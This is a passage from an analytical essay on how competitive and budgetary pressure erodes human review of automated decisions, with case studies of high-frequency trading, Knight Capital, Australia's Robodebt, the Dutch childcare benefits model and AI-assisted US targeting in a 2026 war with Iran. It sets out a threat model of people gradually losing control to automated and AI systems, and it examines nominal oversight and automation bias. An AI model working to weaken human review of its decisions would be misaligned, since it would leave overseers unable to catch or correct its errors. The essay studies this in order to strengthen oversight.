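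One commenter objected that nobody could design such safeguards. A person who saw the first steam engines in 1712 might have foreseen their use in mills and ships, but not nuclear weapons or the internet, and any detailed plan for a permanently good industrial future would have failed or done harm. The commenter preferred to "muddle through", partly because any authority strong enough to control all future competition might be cruel. The essay's author largely agreed that the problem is difficult, but replied that people can still rule out some approaches in advance. Another reader pointed out that if a region of space can be defended perfectly, its inhabitants might survive even if faster competitors took the rest of the universe.

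The essay also includes a counterexample: some religious communities deliberately have many children but have not come to dominate the societies around them. A difference in growth rates can matter less than other forces for a long time.

All these arguments depend on competition. If Davidson is right that a few leaders could coordinate, competitive pressure would weaken or disappear. Hendrycks also thinks coordination could stop it, and urges companies and countries to cooperate to end the competition.

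### The arithmetic of a small advantage

None of these writers calculates how quickly human review might disappear. The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and none of them proposed it. Let x be the share of some activity that runs without effective human review. Let s be the extra growth that unreviewed activity enjoys each year. Then

ln(x/(1−x)) rises by s each year.

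The fraction x/(1−x) is the ratio of unreviewed to reviewed activity. If s is 0.2, it grows by about 22 percent a year. If 1 percent of the activity has no effective review at the start, the unreviewed share is about 7 percent after ten years, which few people would find alarming. It passes half in the twenty-third year and reaches 80 percent by the thirtieth.

Suppose a regulator penalises unreviewed activity enough to cut its growth rate by 0.25 a year. Its advantage of 0.2 becomes a disadvantage of 0.05, and its share starts to fall. The table shows how much the size and timing of the penalty matter.

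| Rule | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 36% | 80% |
| Penalty of 0.25 from year 10 | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| Penalty of 0.15 from year 10 | 7% | 11% | 17% |
| Penalty of 0.25 from year 20 | 7% | 36% | 25% |

A penalty of 0.15 only slows the spread of unreviewed activity, because that activity still has a small advantage. The full penalty is much less effective if it comes ten years late, because by then it has to shrink a large industry.

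The same arithmetic can show what a slower transition does. Suppose AI passes through several levels of capability, spends t₁ years at the first, t₂ at the second and so on, and gives unreviewed activity an advantage of s₁, s₂ and so on at each. The total selection is

s₁t₁ + s₂t₂ + s₃t₃ + …

If every level lasts three times as long, the total is three times as large. With five levels and an advantage of 0.2 throughout, the share of activity that is unreviewed when AI leaves the top level is 7 percent if each level lasts two years and 80 percent if each lasts six. The slower society would then face the next, more powerful systems with most of its human review already gone. But if it used the time to introduce the 0.25 penalty in year 10, only 3 percent would be unreviewed by the time those systems arrived, less than in the faster society.

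This comparison makes a slow transition look slightly worse than it is. By year 30 the fast society would also have reached 80 percent, and perhaps more if its better systems brought a larger advantage. Slowing AI down increases the total amount of selection that takes place before AI reaches a given level, but not the amount in any given year.

Hendrycks argues that selection depends on the number of generations rather than absolute time. This is true of AI systems, so a pause that prevented new versions would slow selection among them. But delegation can spread among organisations while their software stays the same, as in the planning example, so a pause would do less to slow the loss of human review.

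Several of the model's assumptions could easily be wrong. It keeps the advantage constant, whereas in Critch and Russell's story the advantage grows as more partners automate, and in other industries it might vanish once everyone has the same software. The model leaves out accidents, which can bankrupt a careless firm. It treats the regulator as an outsider whose rules never weaken, although successful companies may lobby against the rules or move abroad. It sorts all activity into reviewed and unreviewed, but people might stop checking individual decisions and still limit their combined effect. Share trading differs from the model mainly on this last point.

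### From the trading floor to the algorithm

For most of the twentieth century, people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange matched buyers with sellers. Exchanges then moved to electronic trading, and firms wrote programs to decide when to buy and sell. In high-frequency trading, the fastest form of this, a firm's software looks for small, quick profits and sends orders over high-speed connections to the exchange, too fast for anyone to review them first.

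*High-Frequency Trading Synchronizes Prices in Financial Markets* (2012) reports that high-frequency trading grew from a small niche to the dominant form of trading in ten years, with about 55 percent of share volume in the United States and 40 percent in Europe. *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (2013) cites figures of 40 percent for Europe and 30 percent for Japan, and says high-frequency traders took part in 70 percent of American share transactions in 2010. The higher American figure may partly result from counting every transaction that had a high-frequency trader on either side.

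These figures allow a rough check on the model. If the "small niche" was 5 percent of volume, growth to 55 percent in ten years implies an advantage of about 0.31 a year; if it was 1 percent, about 0.48. Both are larger than the 0.2 in the illustration. Some of this growth came from firms copying one another and from investors choosing cheaper services, so the growth rate doesn't measure how many careful firms went out of business. Still, competition can replace most human decisions in a large industry within a decade, even when the machines are far less capable than today's AI.

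There is good reason to doubt that high-frequency trading could have kept growing at those rates, which would have taken it past 90 percent of volume within another ten years. High-frequency firms make their money by buying from some investors and selling to others, and they hold little stock themselves. They need slower investors to trade with, so their advantage should shrink as their share grows.

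Investors also had reasons to welcome the change. *High-Frequency Trading Synchronizes Prices in Financial Markets* cites research showing that algorithmic trading makes prices more accurate and transactions cheaper. A regulator who restored human review of every trade would have taken those savings from the public as well as from trading firms.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and quickly recovered. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) puts the fall in the Dow Jones at about 9 percent and the length of the crash at 36 minutes. Two federal agencies investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, or contracts to buy or sell something later at an agreed price.

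Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and the main indices were already down more than 4 percent. At 2:32 p.m., a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth over $4 billion. The E-mini is a future based on the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reported that the investor's program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume each minute, however low the price fell.

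That rule made sense if high volume meant there were plenty of buyers. For about nine minutes, high-frequency firms absorbed the contracts. Then they sold what they had bought, and soon they were passing contracts back and forth among themselves. Suppose 1,000 contracts change hands ten times in a minute. The volume is 10,000, so the program sells another 900 in the next minute, although there are no new buyers. Something like this happened on 6 May, when the volume rose and the program sold faster. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that high-frequency firms traded nearly 140,000 contracts but, as usual, never held more than three or four thousand in total.

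By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the market, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, paused trading for five seconds. The futures price began to recover soon afterwards.

The fall had already spread to shares, because some firms were buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares. Most traders' systems then hit their risk limits and stopped automatically, while some high-frequency firms kept trading because their programs still calculated a profit. With so few buyers left, some shares sold at absurd prices, including one cent for the consulting firm Accenture, according to CME Group's account of the day.

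The crash is hard to blame on one person or program. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". The investor's program followed its instructions. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used records of individual trades to show that high-frequency traders didn't change their pattern of trading when prices fell. Critch and Russell use the crash as an example of harm from "diffusion of responsibility", in which automated processes hurt a society though no one in particular is mainly responsible.

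High-frequency traders may still have made such a crash possible. *Rock around the Clock* (2014) simulated a market with fast and slow traders and defined a flash crash as a fall of at least 5 percent with a recovery within 30 minutes. These crashes occurred when both kinds of trader were present, but never when all were slow. The result is suggestive, but it depends on how the simulation's designers made the traders behave, and real slow markets have also had severe crashes.

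People at the exchanges limited the damage afterwards by cancelling some of the worst trades. Nasdaq announced that it would cancel any at a price more than 60 percent away from the market. Most trades did not need cancelling, since over 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10 percent of their 2:40 price, according to the two agencies' final report. The agencies took almost five months to explain the crash, which lasted 36 minutes. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their full findings to 30 September.

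### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Later in 2010, the SEC adopted the market access rule for brokers, the firms that send orders to exchanges. The law firm Seward & Kissel summarised the rule as requiring a broker to control the risks of its market access so that it doesn't endanger itself, other traders or the financial system. The rule lets programs place orders that no person has seen, but requires limits on what those orders can do.

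Two years later, Knight Capital, a broker that handled orders for firms such as E-Trade, showed what could happen without proper limits. In 2005 Knight had moved a section of code in its order router, the program that sent customers' orders to the exchanges, and this broke a function that nobody was meant to use. Knight left the broken function in place for seven years. In late July 2012, staff installed new code in the router incorrectly, and on 1 August certain orders triggered the broken function.

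The router could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 for each. Knight was left with several billion dollars' worth of unwanted shares and lost more than $460 million. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

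Before the market opened that morning, an internal system had sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and identified an error. Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC (2013) also found that the firm had no adequate check on orders just before it sent them to the market. Comparing the number of orders going into the router with the number coming out would have revealed the fault almost at once.

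Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the market access rule, less than 3 percent of what it had already lost. The loss probably frightened other brokers more than the fine did. Contrary to the simple model, competition punished a careless firm in this case, but only after the fault had been in its router for seven years. During that time, a rival that spent money looking for old code would have had higher costs and no visible benefit. Accidents correct the pressure to cut safeguards when they are frequent and the careless firm bears most of the harm. Otherwise, careless firms can go on growing for years.

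### What people kept, and what they gave up

People gave up decisions about individual trades, and regulators have written no rule since 2010 to bring those decisions back. People can still limit a firm's total exposure, stop the market, cancel some trades and hold a broker responsible. The market access rule also requires a broker's chief executive to certify the firm's controls every year, so a named person has to answer for them when they fail.

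This is better than the nominal oversight of a planning officer with six minutes per case. No one claims to check each trade. People decide in advance how much a program may buy or how far a price may fall, and software enforces those limits faster than any official could. The CME was still using automatic pauses in December 2018. When futures fell sharply that month, it repeatedly stopped certain kinds of order for ten seconds to let more traders enter the market, as investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018) reported.

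Such limits give people meaningful control over large losses, though less over how the market works from moment to moment. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) refers to 18,520 much smaller crashes, far too many for anyone to investigate as the agencies investigated 6 May. Limits also cover only the dangers that people have thought to measure. For example, a cap on a firm's exposure would not stop a slow shift in the kinds of companies that can raise money, even if that shift mattered more to society than a brief crash.

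In the model's terms, the rules penalised trading without limits but not trading without human review, which spread unchecked. People lost control of individual decisions, but they could still set the conditions under which machines made them.

### Why one exchange could not do it alone

On 6 May 2010, the New York Stock Exchange had its own rule for slowing trading in a share whose price moved too far, generally by between 1 and 5 percent. When it slowed trading in Accenture and Procter & Gamble that afternoon, it lost orders to other exchanges that had no matching rule, and both shares kept falling.

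Sellers could not avoid the CME's five-second pause, because the E-mini traded nowhere else. The two safeguards operated within minutes of each other, and the main difference was whether traders could go around them. A company that kept human review while its competitors dropped it would be in the same position as the New York exchange.

Only an authority over all the exchanges could close that gap. Two weeks after the crash, the SEC's chair said the agency was working with the exchanges on a common rule that would pause trading in any share whose price moved too far. In 2012 the commission approved a broader scheme, called limit up-limit down, which prevents trades outside a moving band around a share's recent price. Because the rules apply on every exchange, no exchange loses business by following them.

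Congress had created the SEC in 1934, long before high-frequency trading existed, so the speed of this response doesn't show that slow change gives societies time to build the institutions they need. The agency already had the legal power to bind every exchange and broker in the country, and used it once the crash had shown the danger. Critch and Russell pointed out in 2023 that the United States had no comparable regulator for algorithms in general. They would like one that does for algorithms what the Food and Drug Administration does for food and medicines. Countries competing with each other have nothing like the SEC above them, so they would have to agree on limits and check each other's compliance.

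A market is also unusually easy to stop. Investors can wait five seconds, or even a day, with little harm, and an exchange can cancel a trade. But pausing an automated power grid, or the payments a family lives on, would cause harm within hours or days. In Critch and Russell's story, people can't switch off the automated companies because they need what those companies make. Even the story's best ending is a shutdown followed by decades of economic dislocation and perhaps famine.

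## Welfare administration in Australia and the Netherlands: when human review exists only on paper

In the 2010s, Australia and the Netherlands both gave software part of the work of checking welfare claims, and human oversight failed badly in both countries. A government welfare agency has no rival that can take its clients if it keeps checking claims by hand, so the selection pressure that reshaped share trading is weak there. If competition were the main cause of weakening human oversight, oversight should last longer in such agencies. Neither government used advanced AI. Australia's system followed fixed rules that anyone could work through on paper, and the Dutch system was a statistical model that only scored benefit claims.

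### How an average became a debt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns each fortnight, but the department took its figures from the tax office, which often had only a yearly total. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), on the legal blog barnoldlaw, reproduces the overview of the 2023 report in which a Royal Commission, or public inquiry, described the method. The system divided the yearly total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was too high for the benefit the person had received, the system treated the difference as an overpayment.

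Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. She now appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits, so the department asks her to pay money back.

People could correct the figures online, but the debts went back years, and the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Those who confirmed the annual total got no warning that the system would average it. People who never replied also got a debt, and in early trials only about 40 percent had made contact. By late January 2017, the department had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the automated system.

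A Federal Court judge gave final figures for the Robodebt scheme when he approved a settlement with its victims. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). The judge also noted many documented deaths connected to these debts.

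### The checks that disappeared

The older process depended on people. Computers found about 300,000 mismatches a year, and officers investigated the 20,000 that looked most serious, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. An officer asked the person for payslips and, if those didn't settle the matter, could order the employer to hand over payroll records. Officers could use an average only after trying every other way to find the real income, according to Meers, Durvasula and colleagues in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*.

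The department removed these checks in stages. From July 2015, officers applied the new approach by hand and relied on the tax data if a person didn't respond. They dealt with 100,000 mismatches this way. The department then released the online system for 1,000 cases in July 2016 and began full automation in September. It was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the cases its officers used to investigate in a year. It planned 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, about 39 times the old yearly number.

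The most important safeguard was therefore gone more than a year before full automation. In early 2016 a person still handled each case, but no longer had to find out what the client had earned.

The department had a savings target, although it had no competitors. Ministers expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and the Royal Commission found that keeping staff out of the process was critical to the predicted savings. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. The department did not achieve the savings. When the online system failed, it had to bring in many temporary workers to deal with enquiries, and the government later refunded what it had collected and cancelled the remaining debts. The 2026 settlement added as much as A$548.5 million to the A$112 million paid under an earlier one, and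 The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

### Five years of warnings

Before the scheme began, the government had heard that averaging might be unlawful. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, the social services minister received a document saying that the plan would need new legislation. The version that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was necessary.

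The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts that a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, told her supervisor in early 2016 that using averaged income would produce false debts. By January 2017 the newspapers were full of stories about people whose debts were demonstrably wrong. The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at that point, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.

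Several institutions could have stopped the scheme. The Ombudsman's office investigated, and Glenn's report of April 2017 described the debts as accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. Ministers then cited the report in reply to critics. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

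Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, repeatedly ruled that average income could not prove a debt. The department corrected the debt of the person who had appealed but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish these rulings, so other people with debts couldn't learn from them. When one woman took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling on averaging.

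A second court case finally led the government to act. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that an average could not establish a debt without further evidence. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop relying on averages alone. It then settled the case and accepted a court declaration against the method.

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) report in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* that the commission also found "no meaningful human intervention" in how the automated system calculated debts and notified people. They point out that the algorithm was simple enough for anyone to predict the harm. The people with authority to stop the scheme did not need better tools for understanding machines, but they either did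 not receive the facts or chose not to act on them.

### The Dutch risk model

The Netherlands kept a human reviewer in the process but gave that person too little information to work with. The Dutch tax authorities, which paid childcare benefit to parents, used a risk classification model to look for incorrect or fraudulent claims. The model scored each application by its risk of being wrong, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship.

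An official then reviewed the applications with high scores. According to Amnesty International, the official received no information about why the model had given an application its score. The official therefore had a reason to be suspicious but no way to judge whether the suspicion was fair. An official who knew that citizenship had raised a score could have discounted it or complained.

The model also adjusted itself as new data came in, which can turn a small bias into a large one. Suppose two groups of parents each make mistakes in one claim out of ten, but officials check 500 claims from the first group and 100 from the second. They will find 50 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. Even if every review was honest and correct, a model that learned from those totals without allowing for the number of checks would rate the first group five times as risky and send officials even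 more of that group's claims.

The Dutch tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Most were from low-income families, and a disproportionate number belonged to ethnic minorities. Journalists and a few members of parliament pursued the matter for years. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

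Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. Officials and lawmakers decided what happened to families after the model flagged their claims, so better software would not have prevented all the harm.

### Why a person in the loop may not help

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should make them doubt it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people who chose candidates for 16 occupations with advice from simulated AI systems. Without the advice, or with neutral advice, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one racial group, they chose candidates from that group up to 90 percent of the time. Having a person make every final choice did little to remove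 the bias.

Telling reviewers that the machine makes mistakes may not be enough. In two studies, *Confirmation bias* (2025) asked people to judge answers from an AI system they knew was usually but not always right. In the second, participants researched the questions online and then became more confident in the AI's answers, even when they were wrong. More time for checking does not help much if people use it to look for reasons to agree with the AI.

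The evidence is less clear for professionals doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed automation bias and four that did not. All four of the latter tested experts on realistic tasks. Many of the other nine used paid online workers, who earn more by working faster and had no stake in what they were judging, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), however, cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing a wrong answer from an AI. It also cites a study of Kentucky judges, who at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their old habits.

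Expertise may therefore protect people if they also have the time and motive to use it. Benefits officers with a daily quota are experts, but like the online workers, they have an incentive to hurry. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, said in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that people who oversee automated decisions to close email accounts also have many cases and a tight schedule. Officers who review military targets suggested by software can face the same pressure.

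An agency may find it hard to tell whether its reviewers are really checking the software's decisions. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agree with the AI. Outside a laboratory, that measure can be misleading. If software is right in 95 cases out of 100, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 95 times and someone who approves everything without reading it agrees 100 times, so the two look almost the same in a monthly report. The agency would learn more by inserting cases with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

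Review can also make it harder to say who is responsible. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a system can shift attention, confidence and responsibility even when a person formally makes the final decision. In Australia, Human Services was responsible for running the scheme and Social Services for the policy, so the tribunal's rulings against Human Services often never reached Social Services.

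Automation bias alone doesn't explain Robodebt. Taylor and the government's lawyers saw the error and said so, but their superiors overruled or ignored them. Training staff to be more sceptical of machines would not have changed that. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* suggests that a dislike of uncertainty led people to trust the system despite the criticism, which may be true of some officials.

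*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. It also argues that the policies do harm, because a promise of human review makes a faulty system seem safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and the software company blame the reviewer if the system fails.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its form of human review works. The public could then examine and approve the plan before the system started. That might have stopped Robodebt, since the plan would have had to mention income averaging. But the safeguard depends on honest disclosure, and Australia's Cabinet also had a procedure for examining the proposal, which did not stop the scheme.

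### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. When a company relies on consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

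Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency could try to avoid it by having an official approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. Article 22 might therefore still apply to a system that gives an official a score with no explanation.

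Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals more directly with the quality of review. It applies to high-risk AI systems, including many that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

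These duties would have covered the worst fault in the Dutch process, because an official cannot interpret a score without knowing what it is based on. They leave workload mostly to the organisation, since the Act sets no minimum time for each case. They probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt. Under the Act's preamble, software that only carries out rules written by people doesn't count as AI, even if a government uses it to wrongly accuse hundreds of thousands of people. The Royal Commission described Robodebt as software of this kind, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

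The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that assess benefit claims, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply. That is a reasonable ground for delay, because "effective" oversight means little until someone says how to test for it. But the delay gives agencies another 16 months to build their procedures around systems that no one has checked against Article 14.

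### Drift, and then correction

Both cases support the fear that oversight can decay without commercial competition. In Australia, the pressure came from a savings target. The common rules that protected careful stock exchanges would not have helped there, because the department wasn't afraid of losing business.

Robodebt is weaker evidence than the Dutch case that people lose control without noticing. Australian officials deliberately removed the checks, their lawyers warned them about it, and some officials hid the warning. In the Dutch case, each official could review claims in good faith while the model directed their attention to the wrong families.

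Both countries also corrected themselves, which is the best reason for optimism. Australian courts and lawyers ended income averaging, and the government returned the money. Dutch journalists and members of parliament brought down a government, although the same four parties formed the next one. People had lost control over hundreds of thousands of individual decisions but could still change the system that made them.

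That correction relied on conditions that more capable AI might remove. A person with old payslips could prove a Robodebt wrong with simple arithmetic, and a lawyer could check the method against one clear legal requirement. If a model weighed hundreds of factors and usually made better decisions than officials, it would be much harder to show that it had misjudged someone. The people who forced the correction also worked outside the welfare departments and did not depend on their software. If courts, newspapers and parliamentary staff came to rely on similar systems, they might find the errors harder to see.

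Stopping a bad system is also easier than restoring good oversight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions and a body to audit them. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023) reported that the government had accepted both ideas. An opinion article in The New Daily (April 2026) complained that nothing had changed, and described current programs in which a person reviewing a disputed decision can only tell the system to decide again. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney is more positive about the reforms. He thinks they protect individual rights better, but says they do little about the structural causes of the harm.

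Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, had helped expose the scheme. In 2018, one of his articles and a tribunal ruling that drew on it led Social Services to ask an outside law firm for advice on averaging. The firm advised in a draft that the practice was not permissible. The department never asked for a final version, and averaging continued for another 15 months.

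## Military targeting: from Project Maven to the Iran war of 2026

If competition wears away human oversight, it should do so most easily in war, because armed forces have rivals and no regulator above them. Stock exchanges also have rivals, but they answer to a regulator, and welfare agencies have no rivals. The United States military began giving parts of its targeting work to software in 2017, and in 2026 it used the resulting systems in a large air war against Iran.

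### From labelling video to ranking targets

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. The first software drew boxes around objects such as vehicles and labelled them. An analyst still decided what the objects meant, and other officers planned any strike through a separate process. Google worked on the project but chose not to renew its contract after thousands of its employees protested in 2018. Palantir, a data analysis company, later built the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence on one screen.

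By 2024, Maven was providing targeting information for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria, according to RTÉ. Operators who used to search footage for targets could now start from ones the software had found. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in 2024 Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad conditions. Maven was attractive because it saved labour. Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that an Army corps using Maven could do with about 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

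In the Iran war, the Pentagon also relied on Maven to pick out top-priority targets and help choose the weapons, according to senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). By then, Maven included Claude, Anthropic's AI model. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles (Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). An officer who once looked at labelled video could now receive a ranked list of targets with suggested weapons, and had to accept, change or reject it.

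### What American policy asks of people

The main American rule on human control of weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012. The January 2023 version requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase leaves open how much judgment is appropriate. The 2023 rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but imposed no major new limits on developing such weapons, according to Breaking Defense.

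The directive also fits Maven badly. The Federation of American Scientists noted in 2012 that the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further human intervention. If software chooses and ranks the targets and an officer approves each one, the system falls outside that definition, however briefly the officer looks. European privacy law has a similar gap because of the word "solely". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing the American gap by treating the software that leads from detection to strike as a weapon system itself.

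In a memorandum on 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. The memorandum also requires annual reviews after that, which could keep the rules in step with the technology or give officials a yearly chance to loosen them. Gallego wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking what would protect troops and allies if the revision cut testing or curtailed human judgment. Another senator, Mark Kelly, added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep people in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

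### The strike on Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, using Maven. On the first day, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor counts 156 dead, including 120 children. Other counts are higher, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) gives Iran's figure of at least 168.

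The building was once part of a neighbouring compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite pictures show that it gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth from 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019. But the note was in a system not linked to the targeting database, and the people choosing targets never saw it, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises.

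Press reports mostly blame old information. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that investigators also pointed to old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

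The Pentagon had not released the findings of the investigation by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. The agencies that investigated the 2010 share crash published their findings in less than five months. The head of Centcom had said on 19 May that the investigation into the strike was "coming to an end", as Bloomberg's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July.

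### How long could anyone look?

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. That figure describes the pace of the campaign, but a reviewer could have had much more or much less time, because several people can work at once and can start before the bombing does. A rough estimate is

minutes per look = (reviewers × hours each works × 60) / (targets × looks per target)

The military has not said how many people reviewed the first day's targets, so every row below rests on assumed numbers.

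| Reviewers | Hours each works | Looks per target | Minutes per look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 12 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 12 | 1 | 14.4 |
| 100 | 24, over two days | 3 | 48 |

The second and third rows are for a staff of the size Probasco described. The last row is closer to the account of former military leaders, who told Semafor that human reviewers would have gone over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Every row is calculated as if reviewers looked only at the 1,000 sites the forces hit. If they also considered and rejected others, they had less time for each one.

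A reviewer might have needed only five minutes to compare the Minab compound with a recent satellite picture and see a playground. But even 48 minutes would not have let the reviewer find a note in a database they couldn't search.

### Bad intelligence or nominal oversight?

Much of the evidence points to an intelligence failure. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that the United States had compiled over decades and that military lawyers had checked. The military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Livingstone that the missile almost certainly went where its operators sent it, though he had no inside knowledge of the strike. Such mistakes happened before AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian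 airliner, killing 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

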